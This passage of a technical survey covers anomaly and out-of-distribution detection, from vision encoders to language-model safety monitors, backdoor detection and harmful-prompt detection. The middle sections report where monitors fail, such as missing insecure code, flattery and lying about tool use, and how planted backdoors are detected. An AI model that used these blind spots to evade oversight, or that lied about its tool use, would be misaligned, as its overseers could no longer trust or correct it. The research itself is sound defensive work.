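Among BBC articles, the distance of the input barely predicts the quality of the summary. It becomes useful only when the test includes other sources, because the model summarises them worse and the distance distinguishes them from the BBC articles. Perplexity has the opposite weakness, with a τ of only 0.068 on the chat dialogues alone. Adding the percentile ranks of the two measures combines their strengths without any training on rated examples.

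Ren and colleagues use the combined score for selective generation, which withholds the outputs predicted to be worst. As they raised the share withheld, the system first removed outputs for Reddit stories and chat dialogues. It removed almost none for BBC and CNN articles until it had withheld about 30% of all outputs. In translation, where quality varied less with the source, distance alone performed worse than perplexity unless the system withheld more than 65% of outputs.

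Later work confirms that neither perplexity nor distance is enough alone. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) follows a model through its training. On familiar data, perplexity and accuracy improve together, with a correlation of −0.94. On OOD data, the most accurate version has one of the worst perplexities, because the model's growing confidence makes its remaining mistakes raise perplexity sharply. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reported performance of distance-based methods on generated text as notably low. To improve it, the paper measures the distance for each token at each layer and trains a regression to predict error from these distances and the probability of the output. The regression needs examples of good and bad answers, so the detector is no longer built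 from normal data alone.

### Whether the prompt is harmful

Several recent studies fit a detector to safe text and count harmful text as the anomaly. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, needs only 200 safe prompts. The method takes the last token's hidden state, finds the direction c in which the safe prompts vary most, and measures each new prompt's angle from it:

$$\theta(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot c}{\|h(x)\|}\right)$$

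The anomaly score rises as θ moves away from its average for safe prompts, in either direction. Both directions matter because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in one family of models (1.80 against 1.17 radians) and smaller angles in the other (1.34 against 1.82). Across six versions of two small models, AUROC was between 0.937 and 0.964. It hardly changed in versions altered to remove their ability to refuse requests, so the signal doesn't depend on whether the model tends to refuse.

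The scores are probably somewhat too high. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer based on its results on the harmful test prompts, although AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. The safe and harmful prompts also come from different datasets, and the harmful ones form an unusually tight cluster, so the detector may be partly picking up the style of one collection. However, it perfectly separated the harmful prompts from 250 harmless ones with aggressive wording.

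Other harmless prompts are harder to distinguish from harmful ones. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) describes a detector that tracks changes in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, across a model's layers. It works less well on harmless prompts with sensitive themes, such as drug use in a story. Inside the model, these prompts look more like harmful prompts than everyday requests do.

The most thorough test of safe-only training is by Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and took the hidden state at the last token of the model's response, so their detectors act after the answer and not before it. A sparse autoencoder turned each state into typically 16,384 features, about 100 of them active. One of their two methods then works as follows:

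1. It groups the safe examples into clusters.
2. It keeps only the features that are active most often across the safe data.
3. It scores a new response by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, using those features alone.

On the five larger models, this method detected harmful requests, toxic language and attacks on the model's safeguards with an AUROC between 0.856 and 0.937. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.972 to 0.993. The gap is wider at a usable threshold with 5% false alarms, where the classifier caught at least 90% of unsafe cases on these models and the safe-only method caught between 26% and 68%.

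Chen and colleagues conclude that any successful detector must exploit this local sparsity, either explicitly or implicitly. Their averages show only a small benefit from doing so explicitly. Over the five models, their two methods scored 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for the plain Mahalanobis distance. Deep SVDD, which trains its own representation, performed close to chance or worse on most models.

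They then added two kinds of harmless text that the safe set had not covered, one of them ordinary requests for help. The method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, and on three of the six models it usually ranked harmless inputs as more anomalous than unsafe ones. This is the clearest evidence that the score measures unfamiliarity, and that it had seemed to detect harm because the harmful text was the only unfamiliar text in the test. Adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, restored the AUROC to at least 0.962, but the method then relied on examples of the unsafe text it was meant to detect.

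### Adding unfamiliarity to a safety classifier

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combine two separate judgements. A guard model trained on labelled conversations estimates whether a conversation is safe, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector estimates whether it resembles the safe training conversations. They add a multiple of the detector's score to the guard's, using the largest multiple that doesn't reduce the share of familiar harms the monitor catches.

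Feng and colleagues trained their own guards on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, so that these would be new to the guards in testing. The seven include extreme flattery, lying about the use of software tools, and insecure code. The table gives results for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations flagged after machine translation into Swahili.

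| Monitor | New failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The gain is modest and uneven. Much of it comes from attempts to bypass the model's safety training, where the share caught rose from 46.3% to 70.0% when both detectors were added. Every monitor caught less than 20% of the insecure code and of each of the two kinds of lying about tools. Still, adding detectors to a guard with 1.5 billion weights helped at least as much as making the guard twenty times larger.

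The two detectors miss different things. Perplexity is averaged over the conversation, so it responds to flattery that runs through a whole reply but barely to a few unusual tokens in a long exchange. The Mahalanobis distance helped most on new failures that lay away from the line in feature space along which the guard arranges safe and unsafe conversations, and flattery lay close to that line. When a guard is trained to tell safe from unsafe, its features can lose other differences between conversations, and a distance computed from those features can't detect the lost differences.

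The Swahili column shows the drawback of treating unfamiliar prompts as unsafe. An operator can sometimes reduce this problem with little data. Twenty examples were enough for Swahili, though this approach only helps with languages that someone thinks to check.

### Unusual processing behind ordinary answers

A model may also produce an ordinary-looking answer through an unusual internal process. An attacker may have planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, or the model may have learned a bad rule of thumb that its supervisors don't know about. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for such cases by checking whether the model's internal activity differs from its activity on trusted inputs, which doesn't require anyone to understand that activity.

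In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names in an "Alice" group, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 names in a "Bob" group. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice names. They were tested on hard questions with new names from both groups, so they had to accept harder questions as normal and still flag the faulty rule. The task was mostly easier when each group had only one name, as in the original data, probably because detectors could recognise the name itself.

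The Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task reached at least 0.976 with both models. On the other five subjects, detectors for Llama averaged between 0.415 and 0.529. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule for three of these subjects, so the detectors had little to detect. It had learned the rule for city populations and for judging sentiment, but the detectors still averaged only 0.494 and 0.528 on those subjects.

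Johnston and colleagues also split the test questions by whether the faulty rule happens to give the right answer. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where the rule gave the right answer and 0.790 where it gave a wrong one. The detector was therefore no better at flagging Bob prompts when the answer would be wrong, because it was detecting the setting rather than the error.

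More elaborate detectors mostly gave similar results. Across tasks and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a method based on neighbouring points, and of 0.99 with those of a count of newly active sparse-autoencoder features. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, from the same research group, traces success to the squared distance between the average hidden states of the Alice and Bob prompts, divided by the total variance. When the two averages were close together, detection usually failed, whichever score was used. Computing this ratio requires the Bob prompts, so an operator with only trusted inputs can't use it to predict whether a detector will work.

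EleutherAI had hoped to improve on methods that look only at hidden states by estimating how much each part of the network affects the answer. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that these estimates did not consistently work better. Scoring whole batches of prompts worked better than scoring prompts one at a time, but a batch score doesn't identify which prompt is anomalous. After the results on Llama, EleutherAI gave the work a lower priority.

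*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores the change in the last token's hidden state from each layer to the next, before the model starts its answer. It uses a Mahalanobis distance that treats each coordinate separately. The most informative layers differ between model families, so the method combines the scores across all layers.

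In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare how the loss on different inputs responds to changes in the model's weights, rather than measuring distances between hidden states. They make many slightly altered copies of the weights and record how the loss on each input changes from copy to copy, treating the model's own output as the correct answer for the input under test. If the same internal mechanisms produce the answers to that input and to a trusted one, the two losses should rise and fall together, so a weak average correlation with the trusted inputs marks an anomaly. On language models with several types of backdoor, the AUROC was at least 0.98, including on models built to defeat detectors that rely on hidden states. As in the EleutherAI experiments, researchers had planted these faults. The method has not been tested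 on unwanted behavior that a model learned in ordinary training.

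## Why features learned for another purpose carry the signal

The encoders in the last two sections were not trained to detect anomalies, and most had never processed the normal data before being used in a detector. Researchers have attributed their success to anomalies breaking regularities, to anomalies lacking familiar features, to the variety of the training data, and to the way the features are arranged in space. These explanations can all be true at once, but they predict different mistakes, so experiments can partly separate them.

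### Broken regularities

The simplest explanation is that the task forces the network to learn regularities of the normal data, so an input that breaks them changes the network's features or raises its error on the task. A detector should therefore catch anomalies that break a regularity the network needed for its task, and miss the rest.

The comparison between rotation and CutPaste supports this prediction, since rotation features suited unfamiliar objects and CutPaste features suited factory defects.

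The explanation is weaker for encoders trained for another task. An ImageNet classifier never had to learn how a screw's threads are spaced, yet PatchCore uses its features to find damaged threads. The explanation also doesn't account for why an autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 photographs reconstructs a plain grey image better than a photograph, although the grey image has almost none of a photograph's structure.

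### Missing familiar features

The last layer of a classifier computes a number for each class k, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features:

$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j$$

A classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The value of that logit, called the maximum logit, is also a simple detection score because it tends to be lower for OOD inputs. In 2022 Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which says that the score falls mainly because the input lacks features the network has learned, and hardly at all because it contains something new.

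Suppose a horse classifier has two features, a mane detector with a weight of 2 and a hoof detector with a weight of 1. The activations below are invented.

| Photograph | Mane | Hooves | Horse logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Toaster | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Horse beside a toaster | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Horse with its legs behind a hedge | 3 | 0 | 6 |

With a threshold of 7, the detector correctly flags the toaster. But, as the hypothesis predicts, it misses the toaster beside a horse and raises a false alarm for the horse behind the hedge.

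Dietterich and Guyer first point to the size of the activations. They trained a classifier on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from those six classes activated about ten features above a value of 1, while images from the other four activated about six. In a plot of the features, the known classes formed clusters away from the centre, and the novel images mostly lay in the middle.

They then checked that the missing activity came from the object and not the background. They used PASCAL, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and trained a classifier to recognise eight classes, including dogs and boats. Seven other classes, including cats and buses, were novel. Blurring only the object in each photograph showed which features depended on it.

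A novel image can lower a class's logit because features that support the class become less active, or because features that count against it become active. For the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, reduced activity in the supporting features lowered the logit by 6.23, while features that respond to objects and count against the class lowered it by only 0.13. Features that become active when the expected object is missing lowered it by another 1.11. Across all 857 novel images, the supporting features explained almost all the variation in the score. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, though the detector it explains was weak, with an AUROC of 0.671.

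Dietterich and Guyer's test of hidden objects is less informative. AUROC fell to 0.540 when they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp. But a detector that responded to novelty would also flag the blurred known objects, because blurring makes them a new kind of image.

They did not test the horse beside the toaster, because they had removed photographs with several objects from their data. An earlier result suggests the same conclusion. When Reiss and colleagues looked for bicycles among vehicles, DINO did worse on whole street scenes than on images cropped to the object. But the bicycles are also smaller in the whole scenes, which may explain some of the drop.

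Another of the hypothesis's predictions held in its first tests but failed in a later study. Dietterich and Guyer expected the maximum logit to beat the Mahalanobis distance because the maximum logit counts only the features that matter to one class. In their tests, its AUROC was 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10 and 0.818 against 0.635 on the easier of two ImageNet tests. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found the opposite on twelve vision transformers trained to classify ImageNet. For every model, the Mahalanobis distance had a lower FPR@95 than the maximum logit, averaged over five OOD datasets. The overall averages were 37.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, 40.1% for kNN and 53.0% for the maximum logit.

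Unknown inputs don't always produce small activations either. PostMax, a recent detector, divides the maximum logit by the length of the feature vector, which helps only if unknown inputs have longer vectors than known ones. It helps a great deal on several large networks. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz et al., 2025) finds no consistent pattern, noting that other studies found shorter vectors for unknown inputs and that lengths also differ between known classes. The activation counts therefore describe some networks well, but low activity can't be the general reason features reveal OOD inputs.

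### Variety in the training data

A classifier that only has to tell horses from ships can ignore the difference between a horse and a zebra, but one that has learned a thousand classes probably has features for stripes. If its training was broad enough, it may have features that distinguish a novel input from the normal data, even though the normal data alone would never have required them. Those features then place the novel input in a separate region of the feature space.

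Dietterich and Guyer chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80. In both cases, the detection score used only the ten known classes. Training on the 80 extra classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

Both explanations predict that increase. The breadth explanation is that the extra classes taught the network distinctions that happened to be useful for the novel images. Dietterich and Guyer argue that the extra classes made the features for the known classes more specific, so that novel objects activated fewer of them by accident. Two of their measurements favour their explanation. Novel images still activated fewer features than known ones after the broader training, and the Mahalanobis distance, which should improve if novel images move to a region of their own, reached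 only 0.588, compared with 0.540 in their earlier test on ten known classes.

Results from larger encoders suggest that broad training data helps. As the DINOv3 encoders in Barkley and colleagues' tests grew, CIFAR-100 images moved further from the CIFAR-10 features instead of gathering in the middle. Perhaps 90 classes of small photographs are too few for a network to learn to separate novel images from familiar ones, while DINOv3's far larger training collection is enough. No single experiment covers both a training set that small and one that large.

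Useful distances depend on the training task as well as breadth, because the task determines which differences dominate the distance. Masked autoencoders and DINO both learn from large collections of unlabelled photographs, but kNN works much better on DINO's features. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, cite theoretical and experimental work showing that more expressive features eventually make a detector less sensitive to anomalies. Irrelevant directions, like those Mai and colleagues found in tabular features, can have this effect.

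### Neural collapse

Training with class labels rearranges the features late in the process, in a way that matters for detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list four changes that together make up neural collapse:

1. The features of each class concentrate around the class mean.
2. The class means move as far apart from one another as they can, all at the same distance from the overall mean.
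3. The classifier's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean.
4. The classifier in effect assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

With three classes, the means end up 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. With K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K−1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) argues that training features converge towards the classifier's weight vectors, and that they need a certain length to fit this arrangement. Training does not arrange OOD features in this way, so known inputs should be easy to recognise. The paper's detector therefore checks the angle between a new feature vector and the weights of the predicted class, and adds a term for the vector's length. *BootOOD* (2025) also uses length, and trains a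 separate part of the network to assess it.

Tighter classes improve detection when normal features move closer to their class means by a larger factor than OOD inputs do. Suppose normal features typically lie 1 unit from their class mean and an OOD input lies 5 units away. If collapse shrinks the first distance to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, the OOD input goes from 5 typical distances away to 50. If both distances shrink tenfold, it is still 5 typical distances away, and detection by Mahalanobis distance does not improve.

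Harun and colleagues measured collapse in different layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger collapse were better at detecting OOD inputs (correlation 0.77) but less useful for learning to classify new categories (correlation −0.60).

The second correlation seems to conflict with the breadth explanation. If a layer detects novel inputs because it has rich features for them, it should also be good at telling novel classes apart, but the layers that were better at detection were worse at this. The two tasks do differ, since noticing that neither a zebra nor a toaster is a known class doesn't require telling them apart. Depth may also explain part of both correlations, because later layers of a classifier are usually more collapsed and more specialised in its own classes. Harun and colleagues use separate layers for the two tasks. They add a loss term that keeps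 features spread out in the encoder, and attach a further module in which the classes collapse.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite effect on CIFAR-10. Adding a loss that pulls each class towards its centre improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. This is weak evidence because the difference is small and the final part of the detector was trained on 5,000 images of house numbers from the same dataset as one of the three OOD test sets, although the test images were different.

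Researchers interpret an earlier study by Haas and colleagues in opposite ways. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as showing that features close to neural collapse make OOD inputs harder to separate, and that rescaling all features to the same length partly fixes this. Harun and colleagues cite it as showing that this rescaling improves detection because it brings about neural collapse.

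### What a Mahalanobis distance picks up

Janiak and colleagues ask which properties of the normal features make the Mahalanobis distance work. They write the distance from a class mean as a sum over the perpendicular directions in which the features vary:

$$\text{MD}(z) = \sum_i \frac{a_i(z)}{\lambda_i}$$

Here aᵢ is the squared difference between z and the class mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance within classes along that direction.

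Because the score divides by the variance, small differences can decide the result in directions where the normal data vary little. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, Janiak and colleagues got the best FPR@95 mainly from the directions in which the normal data vary least. This fits the breadth explanation, because a broadly trained encoder would have room to represent other things in those directions. But a network can have large average differences in many directions and still detect poorly, if individual scores vary so much that normal and anomalous inputs overlap. Fine-tuning the transformer BEiTv2 on ImageNet's thousand classes increased the average separation in many directions, but detection was no better than with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet-21k.

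Janiak and colleagues combine two measurements that need only normal data to predict which encoders will work. The first, m, is the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the features extend around a typical point. They estimate it from distances to neighbours, since doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2ᵐ times as many neighbours if the features fill m dimensions. The second, |s|, is how steeply the variances λᵢ fall from largest to smallest on a logarithmic scale. Across encoders, a lower product m|s| was associated with better detection for several versions of the Mahalanobis distance.

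They also change the geometry directly by rescaling each feature vector:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}$$

This keeps the vector's direction and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). With β = 0.5, lengths of 4 and 9 become 2 and 3. With β = 1, both become 1, and with β = −1, they become 16 and 81.

The best β varied widely between encoders and OOD datasets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length. Length therefore helps detection in some networks and hinders it in others, which is consistent with Rabinowitz and colleagues' objection to any single rule about length. Choosing β for each encoder from m|s| reduced the average FPR@95 from 37.2% to 35.3%, compared with 36.0% when all vectors had length 1.

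The gain is real but small, and the way the method chooses β shows that the explanation is incomplete. Lower m|s| goes with better detection when different encoders are compared, but within one encoder the method looks for a β at which m|s| has a turning point, usually a maximum. Janiak and colleagues note that the comparison between encoders need not determine the best setting for one of them. The product m|s| summarises something about the features that matters for detection, but it can't be the mechanism if lower values are better between encoders and higher values are better within one.

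A measurement of normal data also gives only one value per encoder, even though the same encoder with the same normal data may detect one kind of OOD input easily and another hardly at all. Geometry helps explain how well a distance measure can detect a difference in the features, but not why a particular anomaly produces that difference.

### Differences that the classifier discards

If the familiarity hypothesis is right about the maximum logit, the fault could lie in the features or in the step from features to logits. A network may fail to detect a toaster because it has no feature for toasters, or because it represents the toaster but doesn't use that representation when computing the logit for horses.

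*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that a classifier with fewer classes than features always loses some information when it converts features to logits. Any feature vector can be split into a part that affects the logits and a part in the null space, which has no effect on them. The paper cites experiments in which researchers drastically altered an image while changing its features only within the null space. The classifier remained confident about images that looked nothing like its training data.

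Their detector, ViM, puts back some of what the logits lose. It finds the main directions in which the normal features vary, measures the length r of the part of a new vector that lies outside them, and subtracts a combined measure of the logits:

$$\alpha\, r - \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}$$

The constant α, set on the training data, puts the two terms on the same scale. A higher score means the input is more likely OOD. On a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, ViM averaged an AUROC of 0.909 over four OOD datasets, compared with 0.866 for the best earlier method. But in Janiak and colleagues' comparison, its average FPR@95 was 38.2%, slightly worse than that of the plain Mahalanobis distance, which uses no logits.

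To keep classes apart, training gives each class small weights for many features that other classes use. Rabinowitz and colleagues hypothesize that the predicted class's small weights for these features suppress evidence that an input is unknown (the attenuation hypothesis).

Suppose the horse classifier has a third feature, for shiny metal, which is useful for recognising cars and has a weight of only 0.01 for horses. A horse has the features (3, 4, 0) and a logit of 10. A horse beside a toaster might have the features (3, 4, 10) and a logit of 10.1, slightly higher than that of the horse alone. The two feature vectors are clearly different, with a cosine similarity of 0.45.

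COSTARR compares an input with its predicted class in three steps:

1. It joins the raw features F to the weighted features H, which are the raw features multiplied one by one by the class's weights.
2. It computes the cosine between this longer vector and its average for training images of the class, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies this similarity by the maximum logit, also rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

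If the plain horse is the class average, its similarity in step 2 is 1, and the similarity for the horse beside the toaster is 0.83. Rabinowitz and colleagues give a real example from Hiera-H, a large vision transformer. For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for unknown images that the network had assigned to the class. The average COSTARR score was 0.647 for the known images and 0.369 for the unknown ones.

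The table shows which parts of the score matter. The measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images a system accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown images it accepts. Higher values are better. The known images are from ImageNet, and the unknown ones are from NINCO, a dataset checked to contain no ImageNet classes.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
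|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.625 | 0.735 | 0.706 |
| Similarity of weighted features | 0.365 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of raw features | 0.681 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.775 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR | 0.699 | 0.782 | 0.812 |

Raw features alone account for most of the improvement over the maximum logit, which supports the claim that the logits lose useful information. The claim that a detector needs both kinds of feature has less support, because adding the weighted features raised the result by at most 0.009. The weighted features perform very poorly on ResNet-50, but the three similarity scores also determine the predicted class, so their low result may partly reflect misclassified known images.

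The experiment doesn't show that COSTARR detects novel features, because the similarity falls both when an expected feature is missing and when an unexpected one is active, and the table doesn't separate the two cases. Rabinowitz and colleagues also find that every feature has a high weight for at least one known class. Even an unexpected feature is therefore one the network learned for a known class, and it is the combination of features that is new.

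### Scoring what the encoder missed

Sivaprasad and Fritz try to detect the parts of an image that the encoder doesn't represent at all. They use a B-cos network, a design in which the network's whole calculation for a given image x reduces to a single linear map, θ(x). Training pushes this map to resemble the parts of the image that the network responds to. Their novelty score measures how much of the image the map leaves out:

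$$G(x) = 1 - \cos(\theta(x), x)$$

For example, if an image has the values (3, 4) in two regions and the map is (3, 0), the cosine between them is 0.6, so the novelty score is 0.4. The method adds a multiple of this score to an ordinary familiarity score, which is the summed distance to the two nearest normal images in feature space.

Sivaprasad and Fritz fine-tuned a separate network for each normal class to distinguish normal images from artificial outliers. For a hard test, they paired each CIFAR-10 class with the CIFAR-100 class most easily confused with it. The same network supplies the novelty score and the score it is added to, so comparing results with and without the novelty score isolates its effect. Adding it raised the result from 0.78 to 0.91 (1 is perfect) for dogs against wolves and from 0.87 to 0.96 for birds against kangaroos. It made no difference for cats against rabbits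 or trucks against pick-up trucks. On three benchmarks, the rate of missed anomalies fell by up to about 40%.

These results suggest that familiarity scores miss anomalies for the reason Dietterich and Guyer gave. The improvement would be harder to get in practice, because the researchers used labelled anomalies to find the best threshold for each class. They also computed the novelty score at a different layer for each type of anomaly: at the input for defects, in the middle of the network for very different objects, and near the end for similar ones. A user would have to know which type to expect. A low cosine also doesn't prove that the missing part is new, since the encoder may ignore an ordinary background too.

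On MVTec defects, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.893, while PatchCore, which uses only familiarity, reached 0.991 in the same comparison. Sivaprasad and Fritz attribute this to the patches' small size. A scratch that covers most of a patch also hides the normal surface there, so something new can appear only if something familiar disappears. A patch-based detector therefore largely avoids the problem of the horse beside the toaster, at least when the two objects fall in different patches.

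### Where the explanations agree

The explanations mostly concern different steps. The training data and task determine which features an encoder has, the input determines which of those features activate, and the geometry of the normal features determines whether a given score reflects the change. All of them predict that a detector will miss an anomaly that activates nearly the same features as normal inputs. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes one such case, the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently labels an input from a new category as a known category that closely resembles it.

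The trap in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* arises because the objects differ too little. The horse beside the toaster is a harder case, because the toaster is obviously new and the explanations differ on whether a detector would catch it. Under the familiarity hypothesis, the detector misses the toaster because all the familiar features are still present. Under the breadth explanation, it can catch the toaster if the encoder has a feature for metal and the score uses that feature. A Mahalanobis distance will respond strongly to the metal only if photographs of horses rarely vary along that feature's direction. None of these studies measured detection on photographs that pair a familiar object with a novel one, which would be the most direct way to distinguish the explanations.

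## Where learned features miss the difference

Distance in feature space measures how unusual an input's features are, but users want to know whether the input comes from a different source than the normal data. The distance can be small for a new kind of object with ordinary features and large for an odd photograph of a familiar object. Li and colleagues argue that this mismatch limits every detector built on a classifier trained only on normal data, and they object to density models on similar grounds.

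In one small demonstration, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with an accuracy of 0.95. But when the Mahalanobis distance on its features was used to detect photographs of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, and dogs also have fur, so nothing in the training rewarded the network for learning what separates cats from dogs. In a plot of the two main directions of the features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The familiarity hypothesis also predicts that dogs are hard to detect here, because they have most of the features that support the cat class.

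Scores based on logits can't avoid this problem, because the network computes its logits from the features. They also confuse doubt about which class an image belongs to with doubt about whether it belongs to any of them. A small network that Li and colleagues trained to tell cars from trucks was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. Conversely, classifiers are unsure about ImageNet photographs that show several of their classes at once, and logit scores separated these from photographs of unfamiliar objects with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

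### Overlap and irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues attribute the errors of feature-based detectors mainly to two causes. The features of OOD inputs may overlap with normal ones, or they may differ in a few directions while variation in all the others hides the difference. To estimate how much each contributes, the researchers took two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The OOD images were close-ups of textures, iNaturalist photographs, and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from ImageNet-21k whose classes don't overlap in meaning with ImageNet's thousand. They compared three detectors:

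1. The Mahalanobis distance, computed from all the features.
2. The same distance after a principal component analysis of the normal and OOD features together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and reported the best result.
3. A linear classifier trained on labelled normal and OOD features, then tested on images it had not seen. They call this the oracle.

Only the first of the three is available to a user without OOD data. Suppose their AUROCs were 0.75, 0.86 and 0.90 (invented figures). The first would then fall 0.25 short of a perfect score of 1. Irrelevant directions would account for 0.11 of that gap, overlapping features for 0.10, and other weaknesses of the distance for 0.04.

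In the actual experiment, using OOD data to choose the directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Their features therefore contained much more of the difference than the ordinary distance used.

The best feature directions to keep depend on the OOD data, so a user can't simply keep one fixed set. With one transformer, Li and colleagues kept the 32 main directions of the combined ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD features. This improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs much worse. ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance use normal data to reduce the effect of irrelevant directions, but they improved the transformers' detection little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

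Fitting the normal features more closely doesn't solve the problem either. The class-based Mahalanobis distance amounts to a density model with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix. Li and colleagues gradually replaced that matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. On a ResNet-50, each step worsened the model's fit to the normal features but raised its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. Dividing by the normal variance therefore hurt detection here. However, Janiak and colleagues found that a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k detected anomalies best in the directions where normal data vary least. The useful directions evidently depend on the network as well as the anomaly.

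### How firm the limit is

A nonlinear method could make fewer errors than the oracle using the same features, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. Li and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they describe the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses the features. For example, if the normal features fill a small disc and the OOD features form a ring around it, no straight line separates the two, and by symmetry any linear score has an AUROC of 0.5. Distance from the centre of the disc separates them perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance also has curved boundaries, so it could in principle outperform the oracle.

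The experiment also tests only the network's last layer of features. Earlier layers may keep details that the last one discards, which is one reason PatchCore uses middle layers. The plot of cats and dogs is similarly limited because it shows only two directions, and others might separate the animals. The oracle's error is best read as an estimate of how much information is hard to recover from the last layer.

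Larger networks with broader training reduce this error, though slowly when the objects are similar. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on twelve models, the largest of which was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, trained on internet-scale data. Even with labelled OOD examples, a linear classifier for this model had an AUROC below 0.95 on ImageNet-OOD, which is an oracle error of over 5%. For every model, the best of six practical scores did worse than the oracle. The larger models still needed a suitable score, as the DINOv3 encoders did.

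Part of the benefit of scale may come from having trained on the objects that the test treats as unfamiliar. In a separate comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues saw a sudden rise in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD among the best models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the collection from which the OOD photographs came, although their accuracy on ImageNet hardly differed. Such a model may be useful for detecting anomalies that are common objects, but the result is weaker evidence that it can detect objects missing from its training data.

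More normal data can make OOD detection worse. Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain the network's weights remain after training, on the theory that this uncertainty is greater for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian last layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the uncertainty about the weights shrank and OOD detection got worse, until the layer performed close to an ordinary network.

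### Domain feature collapse

A classifier can also lose differences much larger than the one between a cat and a dog. Suppose a network learns to sort microscope images of colon tissue into types. Every training image shows tissue, so features that identify an image as tissue never help separate the types. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that such a network discards information about the kind of image, which they call its domain, and may then fail to detect that a photograph of something else isn't tissue.

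Their theorem divides an input x into two independent parts: x_d, which identifies the domain, and x_y, which determines the class y. The network turns x into a representation z. The theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. It treats training as the minimisation of

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

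The first term penalises the network for everything it keeps from the input, and the second rewards it for keeping information about the class. If all the training data come from one domain, any representation that minimises this loss and keeps all the information about the class must satisfy

$$I(x_d; z) = 0$$

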